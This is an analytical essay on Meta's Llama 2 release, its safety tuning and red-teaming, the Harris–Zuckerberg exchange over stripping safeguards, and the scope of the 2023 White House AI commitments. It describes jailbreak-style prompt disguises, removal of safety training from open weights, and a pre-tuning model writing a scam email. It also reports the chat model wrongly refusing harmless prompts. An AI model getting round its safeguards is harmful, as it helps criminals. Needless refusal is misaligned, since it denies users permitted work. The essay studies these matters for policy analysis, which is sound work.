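Nathan Lambert, a research scientist at Hugging Face, told Robison that Llama 2 was "not a fully open source system" but far more open than other recent releases of comparable models.

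### Which terms Meta could enforce

The 700-million-user clause was the easiest for Meta to enforce. Few companies have that many users, and one that put Llama 2 in a popular product would have trouble hiding it and a lot to lose in court. Meta also had some power over smaller businesses. It could end the licence of a company that openly sold a product its terms banned, and sue the company in California, where the licence required all disputes to be heard.

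The ban on using Llama 2 to improve other models was harder to enforce. Text has no label showing which model wrote it, so Meta would mostly have to rely on developers describing their methods, as the Stanford group had done. A company that kept its training data secret could probably break the rule without Meta noticing.

Meta had the least power to enforce its use policy against the people who most worried the senators, such as fraudsters, who could ignore it. Meta published an email address for reporting violations, but a report helps only if someone can identify the violator. If Meta ends a user's licence for breaking the terms, the user must delete the model, but Meta cannot check that they have. The policy probably did more to guide honest businesses, whose lawyers read such policies.

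### Safety tuning

Meta's handling of safety had changed a good deal since LLaMA. For Llama 2-Chat, Meta asked trained workers to write prompts that might draw out a harmful answer, along with the safe answer the model should give. The prompts covered crime, hateful or harmful behaviour such as encouraging self-harm, and unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. The workers also disguised prompts using techniques such as role play, false premises and misspellings.

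After a few thousand of these examples, Meta switched to having people choose the safest of several answers, and used their choices to train a separate model to score safety. Finally, it added an instruction to be safe and responsible before difficult prompts, collected the more careful answers that resulted, and trained Llama 2 to give them without the instruction.

The paper includes a before-and-after example similar to the senators' test. When asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early version of the model wrote one that claimed to be from a traveller who had been robbed. After the safety training, the model refused and explained why scams are wrong.

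Touvron and colleagues found that Llama 2-Chat wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. It wrongly refused a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that they had chosen to sound dangerous, such as one for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". *Llama We Doing This Again?*, a critical review from the time, called the 0.05% figure "clearly very false". Both could be right about different requests, since the figure covers one set of ordinary prompts and people who test a new chatbot tend to ask it awkward questions.

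The base models had no safety training. Meta also chose not to filter toxic material out of the training data, partly because filtering can remove discussion of some groups of people and make a model worse at recognising hate speech. On an automatic test, 24.6% of the largest base model's output was toxic, compared with 21.8% for the largest LLaMA and 0.01% for the chat version of Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues warned developers to add significant safety training before using the base models in a product, but Meta could not force them to.

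### Red-teaming and violation rates

Meta had more than 350 people red-team the models, deliberately trying to make them behave harmfully. The testers came from Meta's staff, contractors and outside firms, and included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation, law and civil rights. They tested areas such as criminal planning, human trafficking, drugs, sexual content, privacy and unqualified advice. Over several rounds with the smallest model, successful attacks fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour, so a tester could still get a harmful answer in a little over two hours on average.

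Meta also tested whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, the most serious risk covered in the paper. In the paper's only sentence on the results, Touvron and colleagues reported that the findings were "marginal and were mitigated". They did not describe the tests or say who ran them, and their list of specialists, which may be incomplete, includes no biologists or chemists.

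Meta tested the safety of the finished chat models with 1,974 hostile prompts, about a third of them conversations with several turns. Three people rated each answer, and the majority decided whether it broke the safety rules. Llama 2-Chat's violation rates were similar to or lower than those of ChatGPT and the open models in the comparison. The version with 34 billion weights broke the rules 4.45% of the time, against 3.88% for the open model Falcon, though Falcon's answers tended to be short, which gave them less opportunity to break the rules. All the models did worse in longer conversations.

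The comparison with ChatGPT calls for some caution because Meta wrote the prompts and the safety rules, and Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that the rules were probably biased in favour of their own models. The tests also covered only English output. The finding that safety training greatly improved Llama 2 over its base version is more reliable.

### How this compares with the senators' questions

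Meta tested and documented Llama 2 much better than LLaMA, addressing two subjects Blumenthal and Hawley had raised in their letter. This time it checked whether the model would help criminals, reported some of the failures, and published a guide for developers. Meta had probably planned most of this before the letter arrived, since the red-teaming alone took several months.

Meta said less about when it would refuse to release a model. When it released Llama 2, it delayed the 34-billion-weight version because it had run out of time to red-team it properly, but it published the larger and more capable 70-billion-weight model. Touvron and colleagues argued that releasing Llama 2 would do more good than harm. They did not specify any test result that would have led Meta to keep it private, although the senators had asked for something closer to a rule.

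Meta's safety tests measured the chat models with their safeguards intact, but anyone who has a model's weights can remove them. The 4% violation rate is therefore a good guide to what ordinary users will see, but it does little to measure what a determined criminal could do, which was the senators' main worry.

### The argument for openness and the case against it

Meta argued that openness would make AI safer. Thousands of developers could test the models, find problems and share solutions, and Meta could learn from them. It cited PyTorch, its free software for building AI systems, which had become an industry standard. Meta said openness would also spread the benefits, since few businesses or universities could afford to train such a model. Zuckerberg wrote on Facebook that more openness "would unlock more progress", Confino reported.

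Outsiders learned a lot from having the weights, which let them study Llama 2 in ways that a closed service does not allow. The argument is weaker on fixing problems. Meta said it planned to release improved versions, but people with the old one could keep it. *Llama We Doing This Again?* made the same objection, that the model "cannot be unreleased or fully patched".

Google and OpenAI kept their weights private and argued that this was essential to prevent misuse, according to CSET. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had told The Verge in March that OpenAI had been wrong to publish its technology in its early years. He predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise". The prediction did not hold even for OpenAI, which released an open-weight model in August 2025. But that release does not show that he was wrong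 about the danger, because he was talking about much more powerful models than Llama 2.

Both camps had commercial reasons for their views. Critics said that Google and OpenAI wanted to keep out competitors. Meta was behind in the chatbot business, and a free model could attract developers and let outsiders do some of the company's research. CSET compared the strategy to Google's Android, the free operating system that most phone makers rely on. Andrew Cornwall, a Forrester analyst, told Robison that Meta was making it harder for Google and OpenAI to compete on price. These motives are a reason to check each company's safety claims, but we can't tell from them which claims are true.

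### Harris and Zuckerberg at the Senate forum

The two sides met on 13 September at a closed session on AI, to which the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had invited more than 20 technology executives, researchers and campaigners. More than two thirds of the Senate attended, according to a Washington Post report republished by the Press Herald.

Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for tighter control of social media and AI, told the meeting that his team had stripped the safety controls from Llama 2 in a few hours for $800. He said the model then gave instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. Two people familiar with the meeting described the exchange to the Post anonymously, and Meta declined to comment. The Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode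 *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023) confirms that Harris criticised Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims*, a second-hand account of a later Politico report, states that Zuckerberg found the information with a Google search and the room laughed.

Harris's claim about the safety controls was well supported, and Zuckerberg is not reported to have disputed it. Harris's claim about the weapon is much harder to judge, because a language model can write confident instructions that are wrong, and none of these accounts mentions an expert who checked whether Llama 2's instructions would have worked.

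In his reply, Zuckerberg rightly raised the question of marginal risk, but finding similar information online does not fully answer it. Unlike a web page, a model can gather scattered facts, explain them to a beginner and answer follow-up questions. To find out whether this helps, researchers would have to compare people who have the model and the internet with people who have only the internet. Neither man presented such a comparison.

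Meta's paper did not settle the matter either, because its single sentence on the weapons risk can be read in two ways. It could mean that Meta reduced the risk mainly by training the chat model to refuse, so removing that training would bring the risk back. It could also mean that the underlying model contained little information useful to a weapon maker, which would make Harris's demonstration less alarming than it sounded.

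Harris also objected to how Meta made the decision, saying in a statement that the company had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe'". This complaint holds even if Llama 2 was harmless, because no law required Meta to consult anyone before publishing it.

In his prepared speech, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) said that Meta were not "zealots" about openness and did not publish everything. He repeated the argument that open software is safer because more people examine it, and added that most people would use Llama 2 through cloud companies with extra filters. That was probably true of most users, though someone planning a crime could avoid those companies. He warned that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi, and said it was better if American companies that worked with their government set the standard.

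Zuckerberg then said that Meta would reconsider its approach if AI systems came close to superintelligence, which was very far from any model of 2023. Altman told reporters that some models were fine to publish but some future ones might not be, so companies should "evaluate the models as they go". Both men therefore agreed that openness should have a limit, but neither said what test a model would have to fail before its developer kept the weights private.

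## Why the July commitments covered only models beyond the frontier

Almost eight weeks before the Senate forum, Meta and OpenAI had accepted a capability threshold in the July commitments. The threshold determined which models the companies promised to examine and report on, not when a company should keep a model private. No model that people could use or download that July, including Llama 2, met the threshold.

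### The document

The seven companies that came to the White House on 21 July were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection, a chatbot start-up. The administration summarised their promises in a fact sheet for the press and published the full wording in a three-page document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*.

The full text has eight numbered commitments. Two concern safety (red-teaming models and sharing information about risks) and two concern security (protecting unreleased weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws). In the other four, listed under trust, the companies promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, study the harm AI can do to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

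The commitments were voluntary, and the companies faced no penalty for breaking them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor compliance. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies said only that they "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" take effect. The commitments outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, which a later administration rescinded.

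The fact sheet made the commitments look broader than they were. In it, the companies commit to testing "their AI systems before their release", without exception. The limit to models beyond the frontier appears only in the full text, in a single sentence above the first commitment.

### The scope clause

Where the July commitments mentioned "particular models", they applied only to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. These commitments covered a new model only if it was more powerful than any of these.

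The five models named as examples differed a good deal in strength, with PaLM 2 scoring eight points below GPT-4 on the MMLU exam. A language model had to be stronger than all of the named ones to be covered, so only GPT-4 mattered in practice. Image generators had a separate and probably lower threshold. All five examples were closed models, and none came from Meta, although it had released Llama 2 three days earlier.

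Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments did not apply to any system no more capable than GPT-4. He thought they would also miss specialised systems, because of the word "overall". His colleague Caleb Withers described how researchers had run an AI tool for discovering medicines in reverse and found thousands of potential chemical weapons. A tool like that could be far better than GPT-4 at one kind of chemistry and still fall outside the commitments.

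The White House did not include tests or a computing-power threshold in the clause, or name anyone to judge how powerful a model was, so each company would have to judge its own models. That is hard unless a model is far ahead of GPT-4 or far behind it.

### Which commitments the limit reaches

None of the eight commitments names a model, so the phrase "particular models" needs some interpretation. The best guide is the term "in scope" or "within scope", which appears in five of them.

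| Commitment | Limited by the scope clause? | What the limit applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Yes | Major public releases of new models |
| 2. Sharing information on risks | No | |
| 3. Protecting weights | Yes | Weights that the company has not released |
| 4. Rewards for reporting flaws | Yes | AI systems |
| 5. Marking AI-generated audio and images | Yes | Publicly available systems |
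| 6. Public reports | Yes | Significant new public releases |
| 7. Research on harm to society | No | |
| 8. AI for society's problems | No | |

The three commitments without the phrase concern what a company does as a whole, so they applied to Meta whatever models it published. For instance, if people found a new way to defeat Llama 2's safeguards, Meta had agreed to work towards sharing that kind of information with other companies and governments.

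The three commitments that were not limited to models beyond the frontier are the loosest of the eight. In the seventh, companies commit "generally" to advancing privacy, protecting children and so on. Wang and colleagues chose it as their clearest example of vague wording, since nobody can say how much privacy work would be enough. The five limited commitments are also vague in places, but they are much closer to something an outsider could check for a given model, such as whether a company tested it or published a report on it. Most of the specific commitments therefore did not apply to a company whose models all stayed at or below GPT-4's level, though the general ones still did.

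Some sentences in the five commitments apply more broadly than the clause suggests. The companies promised to advance research on making AI systems harder to misuse and to help develop a common technical standard for identifying AI-generated content. Neither promise depends on how powerful a model is.

### Llama 2 and GPT-4

By Meta's own figures, Llama 2 fell outside the clause because it scored below at least two of the models that the White House named. Its largest version trailed GPT-4 by more than 17 points on MMLU and by 35 on school maths problems. It also trailed the largest PaLM 2 on all five tests for which Touvron and colleagues reported both scores, by about one point on a trivia quiz and by 24 on the maths problems. They wrote that there was "still a large gap in performance" between Llama 2 and both models.

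The researchers also had GPT-4 judge Llama 2-Chat's answers against its rivals', as a check on their human judges. They said they wanted "a more capable model" for the job.

Llama 2 fell outside the clause because it was well behind GPT-4. Meta published it on 18 July, three days before making the commitments, but the same model released on 25 July would not have been covered either.

The red-teaming and reporting commitments apply to new releases, so a company that published a model better than GPT-4 on 25 July would have had to red-team it and report the results, but not if it had published the model on 18 July. Llama 2 was not better than GPT-4, so its timing is no evidence that Meta was avoiding the commitments.

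### What "current" means

It is harder to say how the clause applies to models that came later, because it depends on the date to which "current" refers.

"Current" could mean July 2023 or the day a new model comes out. If it means July 2023, the commitments cover every later model that is more powerful than GPT-4 was then. Otherwise, they cover a new model only if it is more powerful than everything else available when it comes out.

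Whether the line was fixed or moving made no difference in the summer of 2023, but it matters a great deal over time, especially for open-weight models. A fixed line at GPT-4's level covers more models every year as other developers, including those who publish their weights, pass it. A moving line never covers a company that stays a little behind the leaders. Meta could publish a series of open models, each better than GPT-4, and the five limited commitments would not apply to any of them as long as a rival's closed model was better at the time.

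The wording suggests a fixed threshold, since "currently released models", in a document dated 21 July 2023 that goes on to name five of them, most naturally means the models available that day. A threshold that rises as new models are released arguably fits the document's purpose better. The companies expected the commitments to last until regulation arrived, which could take years, and a fixed threshold would eventually cover models that everyone regarded as ordinary. "Industry frontier" also normally means something that advances, and the five models are only examples. A company could defend either reading in good faith, and because the commitments were voluntary, no court or agency would decide between them.

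Wang and colleagues ran into a related problem when they applied the commitments to real companies. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on them. Two people scored each company separately and agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the researchers attributed the disagreements partly to unclear wording. For questions about a specific model, they examined each company's flagship at the end of 2024, partly because the July text names several companies' flagships. This was a practical way to score the companies, but it doesn't settle whether the commitments covered those models.

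The industry's own definition had the same ambiguity. Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an association to work on the safety of advanced models. According to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, a frontier model is one that exceeds the capabilities "currently present in the most advanced existing models", and members had to develop and deploy such models. Taken literally, this definition would exclude a model as soon as a company deployed it, because the model would then be one of the existing models.

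The Frontier Model Forum later adopted a better definition, which it uses only to decide on membership. *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been "widely deployed for at least 12 months". This threshold also rises as models improve, but it lags the leading models by a year, so a company close behind the leaders can still pass it. Llama 2 would probably have qualified, because the models in wide use for a year by July 2023 were of GPT-3's generation, and even the 13-billion-weight LLaMA had beaten GPT-3 on most tests.

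Regulators could also account for developers close behind the leader by measuring computing power. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes a rule that would cover any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of the computing power used to train the largest model so far. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can calculate it before release, while no one can calculate whether a model is "overall more powerful".

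### The September text

On 12 September, the White House announced a second round of commitments, from Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, has the same eight commitments as July's in almost the same words. But its scope clause covers generative models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company" making the commitment, which differs from the July scope.

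Each company therefore measures a new model against its own previous best. The White House did not explain the change in its announcement, but the July clause would have been a poor fit for the newcomers. Cohere and IBM sold language models well short of GPT-4, so under the July wording they could have signed and then had very few obligations for years. Some of the other newcomers hardly developed models at all.

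Of the eight companies that signed in September, Stability AI mattered most for open weights because it had made its reputation by publishing its models, including Stable Diffusion. The September clause would cover its next model if it was the best the company had made, even if OpenAI or Google had better ones. Stability AI, a small company, therefore took on testing and reporting duties for each new best model, while Meta, with vastly more money and computing power, had them only for a model that beat the whole industry.

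It is unclear whether the original seven companies ever adopted the newer wording. Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified the scope of the commitments" in September, which could mean that the change applied to every company. But the announcement contains no new terms for the first seven, so it is safer to assume that Meta's promise stayed the same.

The September text is also softer in places. It adds that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. Red-teaming has to cover dangers such as biological weapons and hacking only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". That is reasonable for a company like Adobe, whose image tools can't help anyone make a pathogen, but it gives companies more room to decide that a test does not apply.

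The September text also makes its comparison with the best model a company has "produced", whereas the July text's examples are models already "released". Under the September wording, if a company keeps its strongest model private and publishes the weights of a weaker one, the weaker model is out of scope because it doesn't beat the company's best, even if it is the most capable open-weight model in the world. OpenAI did this in August 2025 when it released gpt-oss-120b and kept stronger models closed, though it had signed the July text and not the September one.

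### Three models and three readings

The readings differ widely for three of Meta's models, which are the largest Llama 2, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and Meta published it openly in July 2024 after training it with almost 50 times as much computing power as Llama 2. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model with 8 billion weights, came out at the same time. The scores for the two newer models come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on them. The September column is hypothetical for Meta and ignores release dates.

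| Model | July text, line fixed at July 2023 | July text, moving line | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Outside: far behind GPT-4 | Outside: far behind GPT-4 | Inside: better than the largest LLaMA |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Inside: better than GPT-4 | Probably outside: close to the best closed models | Inside: Meta's best model |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Outside: behind GPT-4 | Outside: far behind the leaders | Outside: weaker than other Meta models |

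Meta's 405-billion-weight model is clearly past the frontier if that line is fixed at its 2023 level. It scored 87.3% on MMLU, slightly above the 86.4% OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in 2023, and was well ahead of GPT-4's 2023 scores in maths and programming. In Meta's paper, it did better than a newer version of GPT-4, from January 2024, on 14 of 16 results, tied on one and did worse on one.

If the frontier moves as new models are released, Llama 3.1 405B has to be compared with the best closed models of July 2024, and whether it passed the frontier depends on what "overall" means. It beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on nine of the 16 results and lost on seven. Against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it won eight, lost six and tied one. Anyone who simply counted wins could argue that Meta had passed the frontier and owed the public a full set of tests and reports. But the model lost to both rivals on GPQA,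 a set of very difficult science questions, scoring 51.1% against 53.6% for GPT-4o and 59.4% for Claude. Meta's paper describes the model as "close to matching the state-of-the-art", which, taken at face value, puts it just short of the frontier. The scope of the commitments probably should not depend on how a company chooses to describe its own model.

The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 69.4% on MMLU, far below GPT-4 and well below the 83.6% of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, so all three columns put it out of scope. But "current" is ambiguous in the September text as well. If it means a company's best model on the day of signing, Llama 3.1 8B would be in scope, because the comparison for Meta would be Llama 2, which scored 68.9%. Llama 3.1 8B was slightly better on MMLU and much better at maths and programming, although Meta did not run the two sets of tests in quite the same way.

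The September clause would not have covered all of Llama 2 either. The largest version beat the largest LLaMA in all eight groups of tests that Touvron and colleagues reported. But the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights, which are the easiest to run at home, scored 45.3% and 54.8% on MMLU, against 63.4% for the largest LLaMA.

### Warner's objections

On 24 July, days after the companies made the commitments, Senator Warner (2023) wrote to President Biden, praising them but pointing out that they applied largely to the companies' most advanced products. He wrote that less capable models were also open to misuse and, because more people use them, "can produce the most frequent examples of misuse and compromise". He added that developers had published a "growing roster of highly-capable open source models" that would benefit from similar promises before release, but that the leading companies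 did not seem inclined to make any.

He asked the administration to extend all the commitments to less capable models. He also wanted companies to adopt licence terms and monitoring that would prevent the worst abuses, including nonconsensual sexual images and help with malware or biological and chemical weapons. These proposals suited closed models better than open ones. Llama 2's licence already banned many such uses, but Meta had little power to enforce the bans.

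On 16 August, Warner (2023) made the same case directly to the companies. In his letter to Zuckerberg, he asked Meta to apply all the July commitments voluntarily to its less capable models, and he named Meta as a company that did not appear inclined to extend them to models it had "released as open source". The sentence suited Meta much better than Anthropic, which received it word for word with its own name in place of Meta's, although it offered its Claude models only as a closed service. Warner seems to have sent all seven companies much the same letter.

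Senator Mark Warner wrote separately to companies that had not signed in July. *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Ramp Up Safety & Security Measures* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2023) lists them as Apple, Midjourney, Mistral AI, Databricks, Scale AI and Stability AI, and describes the commitments as "not fully comprehensive in scope or in participation". He asked each company whether it was talking to the administration about joining, whether it already did what the commitments described, and whether it would go further.

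Scale AI and Stability AI signed four weeks later, and Apple followed in July 2024. How much credit Warner deserves is unclear, since the White House may already have been negotiating with them. The 16 signatories that Wang and colleagues list do not include Databricks, Midjourney, or Mistral, which would publish its models openly.

The September clause met part of Warner's objection by covering companies whose best models were behind the frontier. But Meta's promise still applied only beyond the frontier, and no company had to do anything for its second-best model. Warner also offered no figures for his claim that weaker models produce the most misuse. The claim is plausible, because people usually abuse cheap and widely available tools most, but it concerns how often misuse happens and is little help in judging how bad the worst case could be.

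### The case for a frontier-only limit

People who defended the limit were mostly thinking about the worst case. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper from the same month with two contributors from CNAS, argues that the models of 2023 did not yet appear able to severely threaten public safety. But nobody could reliably predict which future model would, so regulators should assume that the next generation might. On this reasoning, models that advance the state of the art should get the most careful testing, because nobody has any experience with them.

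This is a good argument for watching new models closely, and it supports a threshold that moves with the frontier better than a fixed one. After GPT-4 had been out for a year, people knew roughly what a model at its level would do, and another closed model about as capable was unlikely to surprise them.

Fist also argued that a frontier-only agreement was more practical. The seven companies included most of those with the expertise and supercomputers to build a frontier model, so the agreement could cover most of the relevant developers. Far more people could build narrow systems, and Fist thought securing voluntary promises from all the relevant companies would be "near impossible". The same reasoning applies to small general-purpose models, which universities and start-ups were producing by the dozen in 2023. Requiring outside red-teamers for each of them would have cost a lot and probably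 prevented little harm.

The limit surely made the commitments easier to sign, which was very likely another, simpler reason for it. The commitments were voluntary, so they could include only what every company would accept. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien noted that the seven companies differed substantially over open models, and found it unsurprising that the announcement contained no common position. Because the commitments covered only models beyond those that already existed, no company had to change how it treated a product it already offered, and Meta did not have to defend Llama 2. The White House did not publish its reasons, so this explanation is an inference.

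The argument from experience is weaker for open-weight models. People learned from a year of GPT-4 how a model behaves under its developer's control, but not what would happen if anyone could download a model that strong and remove its safeguards. An open model that only matches the best closed one is therefore new in a way that matters for safety, but the scope clause doesn't account for this. *Frontier AI Regulation* is more careful because it counts a model as frontier AI if someone could fine-tune it to pose a severe risk in even one narrow field, whatever its overall rank.

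Researchers at CNAS explained why this difference mattered to them. Paul Scharre, the think tank's executive vice president, reported that an uncensored version of one Llama 2 model had appeared online a day after Meta's release. Michael Depp warned that a careless report of a flaw in Llama 2 could alert attackers before users had fixed their own copies. Fist thought many of the other promises would be much less effective if companies could freely publish frontier models. He suggested that the government should probably restrict how widely a developer can distribute a model that threatens national security.

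None of them claimed that Llama 2 was such a model. Scharre's sharpest criticism was that the commitments had a "gaping hole". It concerned a line in the fact sheet on when companies may release weights, and it would apply just as much to a model far beyond GPT-4.

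## What companies promised about protecting and releasing weights

The line Scharre criticised was the only one in the White House's announcement that dealt with publishing weights. It appears in the fact sheet under the third of the eight commitments, in which the companies promised to protect unreleased weights. The full text of that commitment has no equivalent line, so whether a company has kept its word can depend on which document one reads.

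### Protecting unreleased weights

The third commitment is to invest in cybersecurity and "insider threat safeguards" for weights that are "proprietary and unreleased". An insider threat is the danger that someone with legitimate access, such as an employee, will steal or leak something. According to the full text from the White House, a company that makes this commitment agrees to do four things:

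1. It treats the unreleased weights of models in scope, meaning those beyond the frontier, as "core intellectual property".
2. It gives access only to people "whose job function requires it". An engineer who designs a chatbot's website needs to send the model requests, as a customer does, but does not need a copy of the file.
3. It runs a programme to detect insider threats, as strong as the protection it gives its most valuable trade secrets. Such programmes usually log who opens or copies sensitive files, so that someone can look into anything odd.
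4. It stores the weights, and works with them, in an "appropriately secure environment" to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release".

The fourth step includes working with the weights because developers can't keep the file locked away. They have to load the weights into processors every time they run or fine-tune a model. The file is also small for something so valuable. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the largest Llama 2 takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

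The White House set no minimum security standard. Each company decided for itself what was "appropriately" secure, using the protection of its other secrets as the benchmark. A New York Times report, republished as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, criticized the lack of detail and noted that the companies had an interest in guarding their intellectual property anyway. Fist similarly argued in the CNAS commentary that because training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars, developers already had a strong financial reason to keep rivals from copying their models.

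The promise probably meant more for the start-ups. Bill Drexel, another CNAS researcher, warned that newer labs might not recognise how hard China would try to steal their models. Inflection had only 40 employees and was building one of the world's largest supercomputers when its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, was interviewed for the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*. A company that small probably had few staff working on counterespionage. Ee and O'Brien mention that the government had already briefed leading labs on cybersecurity. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence on weight security from 11 of the 16 signatories, including Meta, but firms have good reasons to keep such measures quiet, so outsiders can't easily tell what the companies did next.

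### A rule against theft, not against publishing

All four steps protect a company from losing its weights against its will. The law firm WilmerHale's client summary, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), likewise describes the commitment as a defence against rival companies or foreign states that may try to steal valuable information.

Because the commitment treats weights as intellectual property, it almost unavoidably leaves companies free to release them. The owner of a trade secret may publish it, and loses only its secrecy by doing so. The commitment covers unsanctioned releases, such as theft by a hacker or a leak by an employee, but not a release that the chief executive approves. After an approved release, the weights are no longer "unreleased," so the commitment stops applying to them.

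Danger to the public is different from loss to the owner. Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in banking software. The company has a commercial reason to stop a competitor from taking it, and the third commitment strengthens that reason. If the company decides it would gain more by giving the model away, that reason disappears, but the danger to the banks is as great as before.

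The other commitments don't fill the gap. A company has to red-team a new model beyond the frontier, but Ee and O'Brien point out that the commitments don't explain how the results should affect the decision to release it. For instance, the commitments don't require senior managers to see the results before approving a release, or outside experts to test the final version rather than an earlier one. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) reported that companies didn't need an outside group's approval before a release and only had to report certain risks, not eliminate them. Taken literally, the wording would allow a company to discover that its model helps hackers, disclose this in a public report, and then release the weights.

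The best counterargument comes from the introduction to the full text, which states that companies "have a duty to make sure their products are safe" before the public gets them. Publishing a model known to be dangerous would surely violate that duty. But the next sentence explains the duty as testing products, letting outsiders test them, assessing the risks and making the results public, and it does not mention holding a product back.

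### "Only when intended and when security risks are considered"

The White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), goes further, calling weights "the most essential part of an AI system" after summarising the third commitment. It adds that the companies agree it is vital to release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Fist noted that this was the announcement's only reference to open-source AI.

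This sentence concerns the decision to release a model, which the full text does not address. It is also not limited to models beyond the frontier, so it would apply to a model like Llama 2 as well as to a successor to GPT-4.

The fact sheet's sentence about careful release is probably best read as a view the companies were willing to share in public, not as a ninth commitment. The White House wrote the fact sheet as a summary for the press, and if the sentence only summarises the third commitment, the frontier limit presumably applies to it too. Its wording is also weaker than that of the surrounding text, since companies "commit" to investing in security but only "agree" that careful release is vital.

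Even as a promise, the sentence would not require much. "Intended" rules out accidental releases but allows any deliberate one. Neither document defines "considered". At a minimum, someone at the company has to think about security risks before the release, but that person does not have to write anything down or consult an outsider. The company could conclude that the risks were serious and release the weights anyway.

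It is also unclear which risks count. The sentence appears under a heading about security, next to a promise about cybersecurity, so a company could read "security risks" as meaning only hacking. But the fact sheet lists biosecurity among the most significant sources of AI risk, so a company that used the heading to justify ignoring weapons would look evasive.

Each company would decide whether it had done enough. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* found no benchmarks for deciding whether companies had met their commitments, and the White House could not give a timetable for outside checks. It also admitted that it had no way to know whether a given AI product was safe, which Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office, called "a bad place to be in". So in July 2023 the administration could not have judged a release with much confidence, even if it had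 wanted to. Zients promised to use "every lever" the federal government had to enforce the commitments, but Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) reported that there was no exact plan for enforcement.

Meta later wrote a more testable rule of its own. Under the risk framework described in *Meta Takes a Cautionary Approach With AI Policy Document*, Meta would hold back a risky model until safeguards "reduce risk to moderate levels", and would halt development of one that posed a critical risk. Meta still judges the risk itself, and for an open-weight model the result means little unless the testers assume that users will strip out the safeguards. But a model can fail this test, whereas it is hard to see how a model could fail to be "considered" under the 2023 promise. Meta could keep that promise by publishing Llama 2 or by withholding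 the weights of Muse Spark, which The Next Web (2026) reports it released as a closed model in April 2026.

### Three ways for weights to get out

The difference between the documents is easiest to see in particular cases. In the table, the two middle columns apply the full text.

| Case | Model at or below the frontier | Model beyond the frontier | Fact sheet's sentence, any model |
|---|---|---|---|
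| Hackers take weights from the company's servers | Not covered | A breach only if the safeguards were poor | Nobody intended it, so a breach if the company was careless |
| An approved recipient leaks the weights | Not covered | Depends on whether weights that outsiders hold are still "unreleased" | Probably a breach, since the company did not intend a public release |
| The company publishes the weights | Not covered | Allowed, though the testing and reporting commitments apply | Allowed if the company considered the risks |

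The third commitment fits theft best, but even here the frontier limit produces an odd result. The most tempting weights to steal in July 2023 were probably GPT-4's, which OpenAI had never released. The White House had listed GPT-4 as an example of the existing frontier, so it was not "more powerful" than the frontier. Read literally, the commitment therefore covered GPT-4's successor but not GPT-4, although OpenAI would obviously have protected GPT-4's weights anyway.

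The theft of a covered model's weights does not by itself prove that the company broke its promise, because it promised to invest in safeguards, not to guarantee that they would work. A week before the White House event, for example, Microsoft was trying to counter a Chinese government-organised hack of American officials' emails. The hackers appeared to have obtained a private key that Microsoft guarded as closely as almost anything it owned. If they had taken the weights of a new model instead, Microsoft could have argued that it had protected them as well as its most valuable secrets, as the commitment requires.

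### Would a second LLaMA leak have broken the pledge?

Four days after the announcement, Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn, discussed Meta's commitment on weights in his newsletter *There may be less to Meta’s White House A.I. pledge* (2023). He recalled that someone, allegedly one of Meta's research partners, had put the first LLaMA online, and wrote that if this happened again "it would clearly violate the pledge".

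That is wrong under the full text for a model like LLaMA, which was out of scope because it was far behind GPT-4. Kahn had explained the frontier limit near the start of the same article but did not apply it to the leak.

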